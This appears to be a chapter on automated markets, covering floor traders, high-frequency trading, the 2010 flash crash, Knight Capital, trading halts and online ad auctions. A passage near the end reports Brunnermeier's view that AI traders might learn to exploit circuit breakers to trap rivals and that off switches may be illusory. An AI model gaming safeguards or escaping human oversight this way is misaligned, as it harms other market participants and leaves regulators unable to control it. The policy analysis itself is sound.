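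Feeding America, a network of US food banks, auctions donated food at a pace that suits people. Each weekday, food banks place sealed bids for loads of food, using a virtual currency that the network hands out according to need. Managers have time to read the list, check the warehouse and decide what to bid. If bidding is open for four hours, a three-second delay matters about 0.02 percent of the time.

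Some food banks still bid better than others. The winner pays what it bid, so it helps to guess well what others will bid, much as it helped Boston's parents to know which schools would fill up. Small food banks can ask someone to bid for them, which makes up for a lack of experience or staff. The long wait is bearable because a load of cereal is worth about the same in the afternoon as in the morning. A share's value can change a lot in four hours, so an investor who had to wait that long would be safe from faster traders but unable to sell while the news got worse.

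## Human traders and small investors after automation

As markets automated, most people who quoted prices for a living lost that role to software, while small investors came to trade more cheaply and more often. These outcomes are linked, because the spread that small investors no longer pay used to be part of those traders' income.

### Specialists and floor brokers

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) used to assign each company's shares to a specialist, a market maker who stood on the floor and had a duty to keep trading orderly. Floor brokers brought customers' orders to the specialist's post. Until early 2003, specialists sent out the best buying and selling prices by hand. The exchange then introduced software that updated those prices after every change in the order book.

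Until about 2007, the NYSE handled the vast majority of trades in the companies it listed. Its share later fell below a fifth as trading moved to electronic venues, and the exchange closed parts of its trading floor.

The people who lost this business may have been good at the work. *The Economic Value of a Trading Floor* (Handa 2004) compared orders that floor brokers handled on the American Stock Exchange with orders that went through its automated system. It measured the realized half-spread, which is roughly what the other side of a trade keeps once the price has settled. On a $10,000 order, the other side kept $4.43 if the order was automated and lost $3.06 if a floor broker handled it, so the broker saved the customer about $7.50 before commission. Floor brokers did well because they waited for a good offer and took it quickly, which a program can also do.

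### Currency dealers and their computers

Banks' currency dealers went through a similar change, which is unusually well recorded. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2013) examines trading on EBS, the main platform on which banks traded euros, dollars and yen with one another. The data start in 2003, when EBS first let programs trade, and show whether a person or a computer posted each price and which of them accepted it. By the end of 2007, when the data stop, a computer was on at least one side of nearly 60 percent of euro–dollar and dollar–yen trading and about 80 percent of euro–yen trading.

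Trading programs spread fastest in euro–yen because the euro–dollar and dollar–yen rates determine what the euro–yen rate should be. If a euro costs $1.50 and a dollar costs ¥100, a euro should cost ¥150. Suppose a dealer who has been watching another screen is still offering €1 million at ¥149.90 per euro. A program can buy the euros for ¥149.9 million, sell them for $1.5 million and change the dollars into ¥150 million. It gains ¥100,000, or $1,000, because the dealer sold too cheaply.

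By the end of 2007, in the most common type of euro–yen trade, a computer accepted a price that a person had posted. As computer trading spread, mismatches among the euro–yen, dollar–yen and euro–dollar rates became rarer, mainly because computers traded against people's outdated quotes, and to a lesser extent because they posted better quotes themselves. This probably made quoting by hand more expensive, though Chaboud and colleagues inferred the added cost from theory and did not measure dealers' losses.

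Human dealers still had information that the programs lacked. In a 2012 draft, Chaboud and colleagues found that trades initiated by people accounted for more of the movement in exchange rates than trades initiated by computers. People also traded less alike than computers did. If trades had been matched at random, computers would have accepted prices from people and from other computers in the same proportions as people did. On more than 95 percent of days, computers traded with each other less than random matching would predict, apparently because many of them were sending orders for the same trade at the same time.

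On 16 August 2007, the yen rose sharply while computers as a group were selling dollars, mostly to people. The people who initiated trades were buying and selling almost equal amounts until that afternoon, when they began buying more dollars than they sold and the yen gave back some of its gain. This was the most extreme day in the data, but the yen had risen even more sharply in October 1998, before programs could trade on the currency platform EBS. Over the whole period, Chaboud and colleagues found no sign that the computers' similar trading had damaged the market.

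People in the business believed that the dealing banks did about half of the computer trading, so a bank could stay in the market even as computers replaced its dealers.

### When New York closed its floor

By 2020 the NYSE was the only US stock exchange that still had floor traders. It closed the floor on 23 March that year because of the pandemic and continued trading electronically. Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure to measure what floor traders had contributed.

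Because the pandemic was disrupting every market, comparing NYSE shares before and after the trading floor closed would have shown little about the closure's effect. Researchers instead compared the change in trading of NYSE shares with the change in similar shares on Nasdaq, which had no floor to close. If the spread rose from 10 to 16 basis points on the NYSE and from 10 to 15 on Nasdaq, this method would attribute one basis point of the NYSE increase to the closure and the other five to the pandemic.

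Spreads widened on the NYSE relative to Nasdaq when the trading floor closed. Pricing errors, the temporary gaps between a share's price and its lasting value, grew by 2 to 6 percent, according to University at Buffalo (2023), where Roesch teaches. If a price typically strayed 5 cents from the share's value with the floor open, it would stray 5.1 to 5.3 cents with the floor closed. Roesch attributes this to brokers' ability to pick up information from one another in person and customers' ability to give brokers some freedom to decide when to trade. Ringgenberg and colleagues compared the two stages of the floor's reopening, which took place under different conditions, and concluded that meeting in person mattered.

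Roesch also lists auctions among the things that got worse, but Hu and Murphy (2020), in *Vestigial Tails?*, found that the NYSE's closing auction improved. Most investors had to commit their orders by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers could enter or cancel theirs until ten seconds before 4:00. The exchange also left the brokers' orders out of its public forecast of the closing price until 3:55. While the floor was shut, the orders matched at 3:55 rose from 56 to 84 percent of the final volume, and the forecast price moved closer to the final one. Both changes reversed when the floor reopened on 26 May.

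Some of that improvement was almost inevitable, because forecasts are more accurate when nobody can send late orders. Hu and Murphy have better evidence from the years before the pandemic. About two-thirds of the price jump in the NYSE's closing auction disappeared by the next morning, compared with one-third on Nasdaq, which suggests that the NYSE's closing prices were more often wrong.

People on the floor therefore seem to have improved prices slightly during the day, while their privileges probably made the closing price worse. Neither result suggests that a person can compete with machines unaided, since the floor brokers worked inside an electronic exchange that reserved some orders for them. Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* (May 2020) reported no significant drop in the NYSE's market share after the floor closed.

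### What small investors pay

The software that took over the specialists' quoting in 2003 also made trading cheaper. The NYSE introduced it to shares in stages, so Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld could compare shares that had it with shares that did not yet have it. In a 2011 study, they found that automated trading narrowed spreads for large companies. They concluded that computers updated quotes sooner after news, which left fewer outdated prices for better-informed traders to exploit.

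Small investors shared in the savings from automation. In *The Impact of High Frequency Traders on Retail and Institutional Traders*, Malinova, Park and Riordan studied trading in Toronto from 2006 to 2012. Individuals lost money on orders that executed immediately, but these losses moved closely with the bid-ask spread and shrank over time.

For someone with little to invest, commissions matter more than spreads. A $10 commission on a $1,000 purchase costs 1 percent, about 30 times the half-spread that Aquilina and colleagues measured in London. Many US brokers have cut their commissions to zero. Chicago Booth Review's *The High Price of Cheaper Stock Trades* (2026) puts individuals' share of US trading volume at 20–30 percent, up from about 10 percent in 2010.

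### Why dealers want slow customers

Most of these orders never reach an exchange. In *Retail Limit Orders*, Anand, Samadi and colleagues (2026) examined 27 million orders that customers of 19 US brokers sent in May 2020. The brokers passed nearly all the orders for immediate trading to wholesale market makers, which fill them from their own holdings. Many of these firms pay brokers for the orders (payment for order flow), and they usually give the customer a slightly better price than the exchanges show.

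Market makers may pay for the chance to offer someone a discount because the spread they need depends on how often the price moves against them just after they fill an order. If a fraction p of the orders a market maker fills come just before the price moves J cents against it, it breaks even when half the spread equals p × J. Suppose a share is worth $10.01 and 20 percent of the orders on an exchange come just before a five-cent move. Half the spread then has to be 1 cent, so the market maker buys at $10.00 and sells at $10.02.

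Now suppose a broker's customers decide over breakfast what to buy, and only 4 percent of their orders happen to come just before such a move. A dealer can break even by charging them 0.2 cents. It charges 0.7 cents instead, selling at $10.017. For an order of 100 shares, the dollar that the customer would have paid above the shares' value on the exchange is divided like this:

| Where it goes | Amount |
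|---|---|
| Customer's saving | 30¢ |
| Payment to the broker | 20¢ |
| Dealer's expected loss from price moves | 20¢ |
| Left for the dealer | 30¢ |

Dealers give a discount to people who trade by hand because these customers are very unlikely to be sniping, which means trading on an outdated quote before the dealer can change it. The discount rewards being unlikely to cause the dealer a loss rather than slowness itself, since a slow customer with inside knowledge of a takeover would cost the dealer just as much as a sniper.

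The discount can also be misleading. Suppose half of all orders come from these customers and precede a five-cent move 4 percent of the time, while the other half come from traders whose orders do so 36 percent of the time, for an overall figure of 20 percent. If dealers take the customers' orders, market makers on the exchange face only the other traders and have to raise half the spread to 1.8 cents. A dealer could then charge customers 1.5 cents and advertise a saving of 0.3 cents, although they would have paid only 1 cent if everyone had traded together. These invented numbers don't show that small investors lose from the arrangement, but they do show that getting a better price than the exchange's doesn't prove they gain.

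### Who pays the fast firms

Futures traders have no wholesale dealers between them and the fast firms. Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko (2012), in *The Trading Profits of High Frequency Traders*, used records identifying every buyer and seller of a popular S&P 500 futures contract. In August 2010, 65 high-frequency firms together made over $23 million trading this contract, before most of their costs. The table shows what other traders lost to the most aggressive of these firms, which mainly traded against other people's quotes. Each contract was worth about $50,000.

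| Trader | Share of trading volume | Loss per contract | Loss in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | 8.4% | $1.92 | 0.38 |
| Medium-sized and other traders | 31.9% | $2.49 | 0.50 |
| Small traders | 1.0% | $3.49 | 0.70 |

Small traders lost the most per contract, but speed does not obviously explain this, because they lost about as much to traders who were not especially fast as to those who were. They seem to have traded at bad moments regardless of who was on the other side. "Small" is relative, since the group included anyone who typically traded fewer than 20 contracts a day, or about $1 million.

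Small traders supplied less than 2 percent of the aggressive firms' gains. A later version of the paper, *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014), reports that these firms took about 45 percent of their revenue from other high-frequency firms. The estimated cost to everyone else was 0.22 basis points, or 22 cents on a $10,000 trade, less than the half a basis point that Aquilina and colleagues found in London. These estimates compare each trade with prices up to a minute later, so they don't show who made money over a year.

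### Cheap trades and patient ones

Small investors can lose much more through their own decisions. In April 2017, Taiwan cut its tax on shares bought and sold within a day from 0.3 to 0.15 percent. Ching-Tse Chen and Ming-Jen Lin studied about 14,000 day traders' accounts at one brokerage, which, unlike Tseng's order records, showed whether individuals made or lost money. According to Chicago Booth Review, returns fell by 0.8 percent, although the tax cut should have raised the average trader's return by more than 1 percent.

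People traded more after the tax cut made it cheaper, and the worst traders increased their trading most. Suppose someone trades $20,000 a month and loses 30 cents on every $100, or $60 in total. If a tax cut reduces the loss to 25 cents but he trades 45 percent more, as the people with the smallest accounts did, he loses $72.50. Chen and Lin also found that traders became less careful, using more round-number prices and becoming more likely to leave orders unattended. The least sophisticated traders' annual losses rose from about 6 percent of their portfolios to about 9 percent after the tax cut.

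Taiwan still ran batch auctions every five seconds in 2017, which left little room for latency arbitrage. Faster machines are therefore unlikely to have caused these losses, and a speed bump would not have prevented them.

Waiting, however, can save investors money. Anand and colleagues found that small investors' limit orders cost about 10 basis points less than comparable orders that traded at once, or $10 on a $10,000 trade. They included the cost of orders that never traded, which a fair comparison requires. Suppose an investor wants a share worth $10.01. She can buy at once for $10.02, 1 cent more than it is worth, or bid $10.00 and wait. Suppose her bid succeeds 65 percent of the time, saving her 1 cent, and the other 35 percent of the time she gives up and pays $10.03, losing 2 cents. Waiting then costs her an average of 0.05 cents a share, compared with 1 cent for buying at once.

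In the study, about 65 percent of the limit orders for large and medium-sized companies' shares traded, and more than 60 percent of all limit orders stayed open for at least ten minutes. Snipers can trade against such orders when their prices become outdated, but the benefit of patience was much larger than the average cost of sniping. The main reservation is that people choose which kind of order to use. Anand and colleagues adjusted for the share, broker, time and order size, but patient investors may differ in other ways. Malinova and colleagues followed limit orders in Toronto for longer and got mixed results.

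### Trading while people sleep

On Sunday 6 December 2026, US exchanges began trading shares through the night. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Exchanges Launch 23-Hour Trading, Five Days a Week* (2026) lists Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X. Trading now runs from 9 p.m. New York time until 8 p.m. the next day, and markets still close at weekends.

An investor in New York who sleeps from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. now misses eight hours of the 23-hour trading day. If bad news breaks at 2 a.m., a program or a night-shift trader can respond on an exchange at once, but she can't. She could hardly have done so before either, and if she has no orders waiting, she loses only the chance to sell before the price falls.

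The greater risk is to orders she left open. If her broker keeps them active overnight, she might buy at a price that is too high given the news. An order to sell if the price falls to $9.50 could be triggered by a dip that reverses by morning. Such dips may be more common at night. In ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026), Ryan Szakacs of J.P. Morgan Asset Management warns of wider spreads and larger short-term price moves. Overnight trading through brokers and banks made up only 0.8 percent of the total in the spring of 2026, up from 0.1 percent in 2021.

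The safest response is to cancel waiting orders before bed or make sure they expire. Long-term investors can mostly ignore the change, because the 4 p.m. auction still sets the official closing price. The new hours also suit some people better than the old ones. The exchanges introduced them mainly for investors abroad, and 9 p.m. in New York is 11 the next morning in Tokyo.

### The record on the four tests

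Small investors can easily start trading, since they can open an account on a phone and often pay no commission. But a person typing quotes has little chance of succeeding as a market maker, even where no rule keeps anyone out. Baron and colleagues identified 737 slower market makers in the August 2010 futures data. As a group, they lost money over the one-minute periods the study measured, and 69 percent of their losses went to aggressive high-frequency firms. Even well-equipped new high-frequency firms earned less than established ones and were more likely to quit.

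Small investors get better terms than they did before automation, and a dealer may even charge them less because they are slow. Their large losses come from trading too often, which no rule about speed would fix.

Small investors now find it harder to understand how their trades are handled. An investor can see the price she paid but would struggle to tell whether her broker chose the dealer with the best price or the one that paid the broker most. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *New Study Analyzes How Electronic Trading Is Changing the Retail Investment Market*, the SEC has adopted rules requiring more disclosure of what small investors pay to trade, which should help them compare brokers.

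A small investor can still cancel an order or sell her shares whenever she is awake. That is often enough for most savers, but it would not be if prices collapsed and recovered within a few minutes.

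## Crashes, trading halts and the time people need to intervene

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within 36 minutes. Few people could have understood what was happening in that time, let alone stopped it. People can lose oversight in this way even when everyone trades on fair terms and nobody cheats, so rules against latency arbitrage don't necessarily prevent it.

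### The flash crash of 2010

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, combine the official report by two US regulators with records of every trade in the main S&P 500 futures contract. In New York time, the crash went like this:

1. **2:32 p.m.** A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owns.
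2. **2:32 to 2:45.** The program sells about 35,000 contracts. Some of the buyers sell shares at the same time, which carries the fall into the stock market.
3. **2:45:28.** Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain in the order book, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The exchange's computer pauses trading for five seconds.
4. **2:45:33.** Trading resumes. The price steadies and soon starts to rise.
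5. **2:40 to 3:00.** More than 300 shares and funds trade at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level, in over 20,000 separate trades.
6. **3:08.** The futures price is almost back to where it started.

The fund company had set its program to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would aim to sell about 900 in the next. But volume also rises when fast firms pass the same contracts back and forth. If they doubled it to 20,000, the program would aim to sell 1,800, even with no new long-term buyers. According to the official report, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts in the 14 seconds just before the pause but added only about 200 to their holdings.

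The company's previous sale of this size, made partly by hand, took more than five hours, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). This time the program finished in about 20 minutes.

Kirilenko and colleagues classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders, the most active of those that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. These accounts traded much the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the other market makers never held more than 1,500. Both groups make money by buying and reselling quickly, so they were neither willing nor able to absorb a sale of 75,000 contracts. Shortly before the pause, as prices fell further, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had just bought. Long-term sellers sold about 80,000 contracts during the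 crash, while long-term buyers bought only 50,000, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

Navinder Sarao, a London trader, was also cheating that day, and later pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel. How much those orders contributed to the crash is disputed, but the sale and the shortage of buyers could have caused serious trouble without them.

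### Five seconds in Chicago

The Chicago exchange's software paused trading for five seconds because waiting orders were about to push the price down by more than six index points, roughly half a percent, in one cascade. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction at a single price, so the pause was in effect a batch auction.

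CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to supply the missing buy orders. The timing supports this, especially because the fund's program kept selling until 2:51, well into the recovery. But this was only one event, and bargain hunters might have arrived at 2:45:33 even without the pause.

The pause probably helped programs, and people who already knew what they wanted to buy, more than anyone who first had to find out why the price had fallen. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event.

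The greatest harm to small investors came from stop-loss orders they had left with their brokers. An investor with a $40 share might have asked her broker to sell if it fell to $36. Once it did, the broker would sell at the best available bid, however low. On 6 May, the best remaining bid for some shares was a penny, because market makers had posted bids they never expected anyone to accept. Exchanges later cancelled trades at least 60 percent away from the earlier price, so she would have got her share back if it had sold at $15, but not if it had sold at $18.

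### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital took about 45 minutes to stop a fault, even though it was inside their own firm. Knight was a broker and market maker that accounted for about a tenth of US share trading. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what went wrong.

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to different exchanges. It still contained old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Two years later, programmers moved the function that signaled to this code when an order was complete, but didn't retest the code. In late July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers, but not the eighth. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on the old code. On the eighth server, that switch still turned on the old code, so an order for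 500 shares would keep triggering purchases long after all 500 had been bought.

Knight turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. It ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost over $460 million.

Knight's staff had a chance to catch the fault before the market opened, when the firm's computers sent them 97 emails mentioning an error. Nobody acted on the emails, because the firm had not designed such messages as alarms. After the opening, senior staff could see a huge position building up, but their monitoring screen didn't show the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't stop orders. Technicians had time to intervene but didn't yet understand the fault, and they made it worse by removing the new software from the seven servers that were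 working properly, which caused the old code to run there too.

An automatic limit could have stopped Knight's trading before anyone had found the fault. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but had not connected it to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a connected limit would have stopped the orders within a second, though one that low might also have interrupted ordinary business. A limit of $100 million would have stopped the trading after about 40 seconds, with a loss of about $7 million if losses grew in proportion to the positions.

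In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half the trading while the price moved by over 10 percent. Some people trading that morning got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

### How much time each safeguard gives

The Dow Jones index fell about 9 percent in the 2010 crash, short of the 10 percent fall needed to set off the market-wide circuit breakers of the time. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the SEC approved halts for individual shares that June. Exchanges began replacing these halts with price bands in 2013.

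| Safeguard | What sets it off | Time it gives people |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago futures pause, 2010 | Waiting orders about to cause a cascade | 5 seconds |
| Single-stock halt, 2010 | A 10 percent move within five minutes | 5 minutes |
| Single-stock price band | A quote stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | At least 5 minutes |
| Market-wide circuit breaker | S&P 500 down 7 or 13 percent from the previous close | 15 minutes, unless late in the day |
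| Market-wide circuit breaker | S&P 500 down 20 percent | Rest of the day |
| Pre-trade risk check | An order that breaks a preset limit | None needed |

A price band blocks trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company the limit is normally 5 percent, so a share that has averaged $40 can trade only between $38 and $42. The investor with the stop-loss order can no longer sell for a penny, and she doesn't have to do anything to be protected. A halt, however, helps her only if she notices it. Fifteen minutes is long enough for a fund manager to read the news and telephone colleagues, but an investor who is teaching a class probably won't find out about the halt until it is over.

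Risk checks act earliest. An SEC rule requires brokers to block mistaken orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, before they reach the market. Each broker's chief executive must certify the controls every year. The rule was already in force when Knight failed, so the failure points to poor compliance at least as much as to a gap in the law.

### When halts get in the way

SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts in individual shares and funds on US exchanges on 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares. The S&P 500 fell about 5 percent in early trading, too little to trigger a market-wide halt. Most of the halts involved exchange-traded funds, which own a basket of shares but trade like a single share. Some of these funds fell by a third or more, although the shares they owned had fallen far less.

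Halts made such gaps harder to close. Suppose a fund owns two shares that were each worth $50. One now trades at $48, and trading in the other is halted. If a market maker fears the second could reopen as low as $35, it may bid only $83 for a basket that turns out to be worth $96. The low bid can then trigger a halt in the fund itself. Price bands also limit rises, so a fund that has fallen too far may have to wait to recover. Exchanges have since changed how they reopen halted shares.

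A different complaint is that halts cause the falls they are meant to stop. If trading halts when the market is down 7 percent, someone who needs cash that day may sell at 6 percent for fear of being unable to sell later, and if enough people do so the market falls to 7. Economists call this the magnet effect. China in January 2016 looks like an example. Its exchanges had just introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January the market reached the first limit within 15 minutes of opening, and the second about two minutes after trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rule that night, after it had been in force for four days.

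The Chinese market was already falling, so the rule may have been only partly to blame. The rule's two limits were also unusually close together. The US circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, and an industry working group found no significant rush to sell as the market neared the limit. The magnet effect therefore seems to be a good reason to keep the limits far apart, but a weak reason to have no halts.

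### When nobody can explain the price

Trading halts rest on the assumption that people can use the time to find out what happened. Markus Brunnermeier, a Princeton economist, questioned that assumption at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole conference in August 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (Brunnermeier, 2026) describes a possible future of asymmetric understanding, in which AI traders can predict how people will respond but people systematically misread the AI traders.

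Under asymmetric understanding, people lack the concepts to understand the AI's reasons. This differs from a gap in information, where two bond traders may disagree about the next interest-rate decision because one is better informed, but each knows what the other means by a rate rise. Brunnermeier's example of asymmetric understanding is a move that the program AlphaGo made against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators thought it was a mistake and only later saw why it was strong.

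People can safely use many things they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before scientists discovered how it worked, and the discovery didn't change how they prescribed it. Unlike aspirin, though, a trading program may change its behaviour in response to what people expect of it.

There is some evidence for half of this picture, that people fail to understand algorithms. The Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026) records a May 2026 conference at which the economist Thierry Foucault described experiments where algorithms learned to set prices for an asset. Their behavior was easy to describe but very hard to predict or explain. The experiments don't show that algorithms understand people. Brunnermeier calls his policy ideas speculative and thinks AI's benefits to finance probably outweigh the risks.

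If he is right, though, crashes could last longer. A trader who buys during a crash is betting that the price has fallen too far, and few people would make that bet if they couldn't tell why it fell. Brunnermeier accepts that circuit breakers have helped contain flash crashes, but he expects AI traders to learn to exploit them, for instance by setting off a halt to trap a rival. A rival that needs to raise cash by the end of the day may then have to sell cheaply in the auction that reopens trading.

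Brunnermeier is even more doubtful about an off switch for AI trading. Suppose a program plans to buy $10 million of shares and sell $10 million of futures, so that gains on the futures would offset losses on the shares if the market fell. If a regulator switches it off after it has bought the shares but before it has sold the futures, a 3 percent fall costs its owner $300,000. The switch could leave thousands of programs in this position at once, while also shutting down the ones that supply most of the market's quotes. A regulator who expects that result may never dare to use the switch, which is why he calls it partly an illusion.

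He also doesn't think that requiring human approval of large trades would solve the problem. Programs would act unchecked when it matters most if too few trades needed approval, and people would stop reading the trades if too many did. Someone who can't understand a trade also can't judge it, but can still be blamed for it.

### A separate market for people

Brunnermeier's main proposal is to split the market into two venues, one for slow, simple orders and one for the fast trading that AI dominates. If the fast venue failed, people could still trade in the slow one, and the regulator could temporarily let essential business move there. This would make the threat to use an off switch more credible. Regular use of the slow venue would also keep people in practice at trading without AI.

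Brunnermeier does not say who would do the buying. In the model of latency arbitrage described earlier, half the spread was 1 cent when nine investors arrived each minute. If only one a minute came to the human venue, half the spread would be 5 cents, because that one customer would have to cover the market maker's losses from outdated quotes. An auction every few minutes would reduce those losses, but it would not produce buyers in a crash, when the venue would suddenly have to absorb far more selling than its dealers were used to. In 2010 even the busiest market makers could hold only a small fraction of what one fund wanted to sell. A serious fallback would probably need dealers with a duty to buy and enough capital to do it, and somebody would have to pay them to stand by.

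Keeping AI out would be harder still. An exchange can remove most of the advantage of speed by collecting orders into an auction every ten minutes, but it can't tell whether the person who typed an order was following a chatbot's advice. Rajan, in *Discussion of Brunnermeier's "Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance"*, asks whether the contest is between people and AI or between people who all use AI. If everyone uses AI, people trading on the slow venue would have time to act, but their orders would still reflect machine judgement, and they might still be unable to explain the price.

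The two venues would also need some connection. If traders can buy in one and sell in the other, a crash will spread between them, as it did from futures to shares in 2010. If they can't, the same share may have two very different prices, and nobody will know which to trust. Splitting up trading also has its own risks. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Madhavan, which found that the funds with the most extreme prices in the flash crash had relatively fragmented trading.

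The everyday cost might be bearable. In a hypothetical example, a fund trades £1 billion of shares a year, sends 2 percent of that to the human venue and pays 0.1 percent more there, which adds £20,000. The London estimates imply that the fund already loses more than twice that to races between fast firms. The example leaves out the standby dealers, who could cost much more. Brunnermeier lists the loss of liquidity in normal times among the open questions.

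Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible* compares a human fallback to the spare trading floor that the writer's old bank kept in South London, which was used only once a year, when staff checked that its elderly computers still worked. But the spare floor connected the bank to a market that was still running, while a human fallback would have to provide the market as well. The nearest recent test was of the reverse situation, when the New York Stock Exchange closed its floor in 2020 and electronic trading continued without the people who worked there.

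Rajan would rather start with tools that regulators already have, such as requiring traders to put up more of their own money and limiting how large or indebted they can become. He also suggests that AI might keep buying when people panic. He thinks the greatest danger may be many AI systems doing the same thing at once. To test how likely that was, he asked three chatbots to make "Mary had a little lamb" more elegant and got three quite different verses. This is weak evidence about trading, because trading programs are all built to pursue the same profits. At the Atlanta Fed's conference, the investor Paul Kedrosky described simulations in which markets began to move in step once adaptive AI made up about 6 percent of them. Foucault was less sure that AI would make traders more alike, because fund managers can now choose from thousands of data sets.

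Rajan concludes that big policy changes need more experience and debate. Central bankers at Jackson Hole seemed in no hurry either. Susan Collins, president of the Boston Fed, told Saphir of Reuters that papers setting out stark alternatives can help the discussion, but she and her colleagues were more concerned with nearer-term effects of AI.

Brunnermeier also proposes a more modest step that regulators could take much sooner, which is to test whether banks and exchanges would keep working if a widely used AI model failed or its supplier suddenly withdrew it. Brunnermeier's slides cite the withdrawal of Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026 as an example of the danger. The test would show which firms could still trade if they had to switch to another model or do without one, though it would not create a human market.

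## Advertising auctions that no person can watch

A trading halt gives people at least a few minutes to find out what has gone wrong. An advertising slot on a web page exists only while the page loads, so nobody can pause the sale long enough to examine it. How well people do in these auctions depends on which instructions their software accepts beforehand and whether they can trust its reports afterwards.

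### From page load to advertisement

Suppose a reader opens a newspaper article about hiking, and the page has room for a banner. A typical auction might go like this, with times in milliseconds after the page starts to load:

1. **0.** Code on the page asks several ad exchanges for offers.
2. **20.** Each exchange sends a bid request to the buyers' software. The request describes the page, the slot, the reader's device and her rough location. It usually includes a code that identifies her browser, a minimum price and a deadline of 100 milliseconds.
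3. **20 to 120.** Each buyer's program looks up what it knows about her, estimates how likely she is to respond to its advertisement, and bids or declines.
4. **120.** Each exchange ignores late bids and reports its best offer.
5. **150.** The newspaper's ad server, the program that chooses what fills each slot, compares these offers with any advertisements that the newspaper's staff have sold directly.
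6. **200.** The browser starts to download the winning advertisement.

The exchange compares all bids at the deadline, so a bid that arrives after 30 milliseconds has no advantage over one that arrives after 90. The sale is already a kind of batch auction for a single item, and there is no outdated quote to race for. A buyer needs a computer fast enough to meet the deadline but gains little from a faster one.

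Even if pages loaded slowly enough for people to bid, paying them to do it would cost too much. Buyers quote prices per thousand showings, so a price of $4 means 0.4 cents per showing. An employee paid $20 an hour costs about 0.56 cents a second, so one second of her time would cost her employer more than the showing itself.

### Why bidding became harder

Until the late 2010s, most exchanges used second-price rules, under which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose three advertisers value a thousand showings at $6, $4 and $3 and bid those amounts. The first wins and pays $4. She could not do better by bidding less, since a bid of $5 would still cost her $4 and a bid of $3.50 would lose. Her best bid is what the showings are worth to her, so she can work it out before the auction without knowing anything about her rivals.

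Under first-price rules, the winner pays her own bid. If she bids $6, she gains nothing. She would like to bid $4.01, but she can't see the other bids. Suppose the best rival bid is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $6:

| Her bid | Chance of winning | Gain if she wins | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 33% | $4 | $1.33 |
| $3 | 50% | $3 | $1.50 |
| $4 | 67% | $2 | $1.33 |
| $5 | 83% | $1 | $0.83 |
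| $6 | 100% | $0 | $0 |

She should bid $3. But if the best rival bid is usually between $2 and $4, she should bid $4. The best bid changes with the page, the hour and the reader, and she can learn it only from the results of a great many auctions. Using software to make these guesses is called bid shading.

Exchanges had good reasons to switch. Once publishers began asking several exchanges for bids at the same time, the highest bidder could lose under second-price rules. Suppose one exchange has bids of $6 and $2, and another has bids of $3.00 and $2.90. They offer the publisher $2 and $2.90, so the second exchange wins, even though an advertiser on the first had bid twice as much as anyone on the second. Some exchanges had also lost buyers' trust by adding fees or adjusting minimum prices after seeing the bids. Most moved to first-price rules between 2017 and 2019, and Google's exchange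 completed its move in September 2019. The new rule is easier to explain but makes bidding by hand much harder.

### Stating a goal instead of a bid

Auto-bidding software takes over the whole calculation. The owner of a shoe shop might ask for as many sales as possible for $1,000 a week, at no more than $20 of advertising per sale. For each slot, the software estimates the chance that this viewer will buy and multiplies it by what a sale is worth:

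bid = pacing factor × chance of a sale × target cost per sale

If a sale is worth $20 to the advertiser, a viewer with a one-in-1,000 chance of buying is worth 2 cents, or $20 per thousand showings. A viewer with a one-in-10,000 chance is worth $2 per thousand. The software multiplies each bid by a pacing factor, which starts at 1. If the budget is running out by Wednesday, the software lowers the factor to, say, 0.8, which cuts every bid by a fifth. Under first-price rules, it then shades the bids, which means lowering them further.

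The owner could not do this herself for thousands of slots a minute, and the software may well find her cheaper customers, but it optimizes for the goal as measured. A shopper who has already put shoes in an online basket looks like an excellent prospect. Suppose 1,000 such people would make 100 purchases without any advertising and 105 with it. If the campaign costs $1,000 and the software counts every buyer who saw an advertisement, it reports 105 sales at about $9.50 each, although the advertising caused only five of them, at $200 each.

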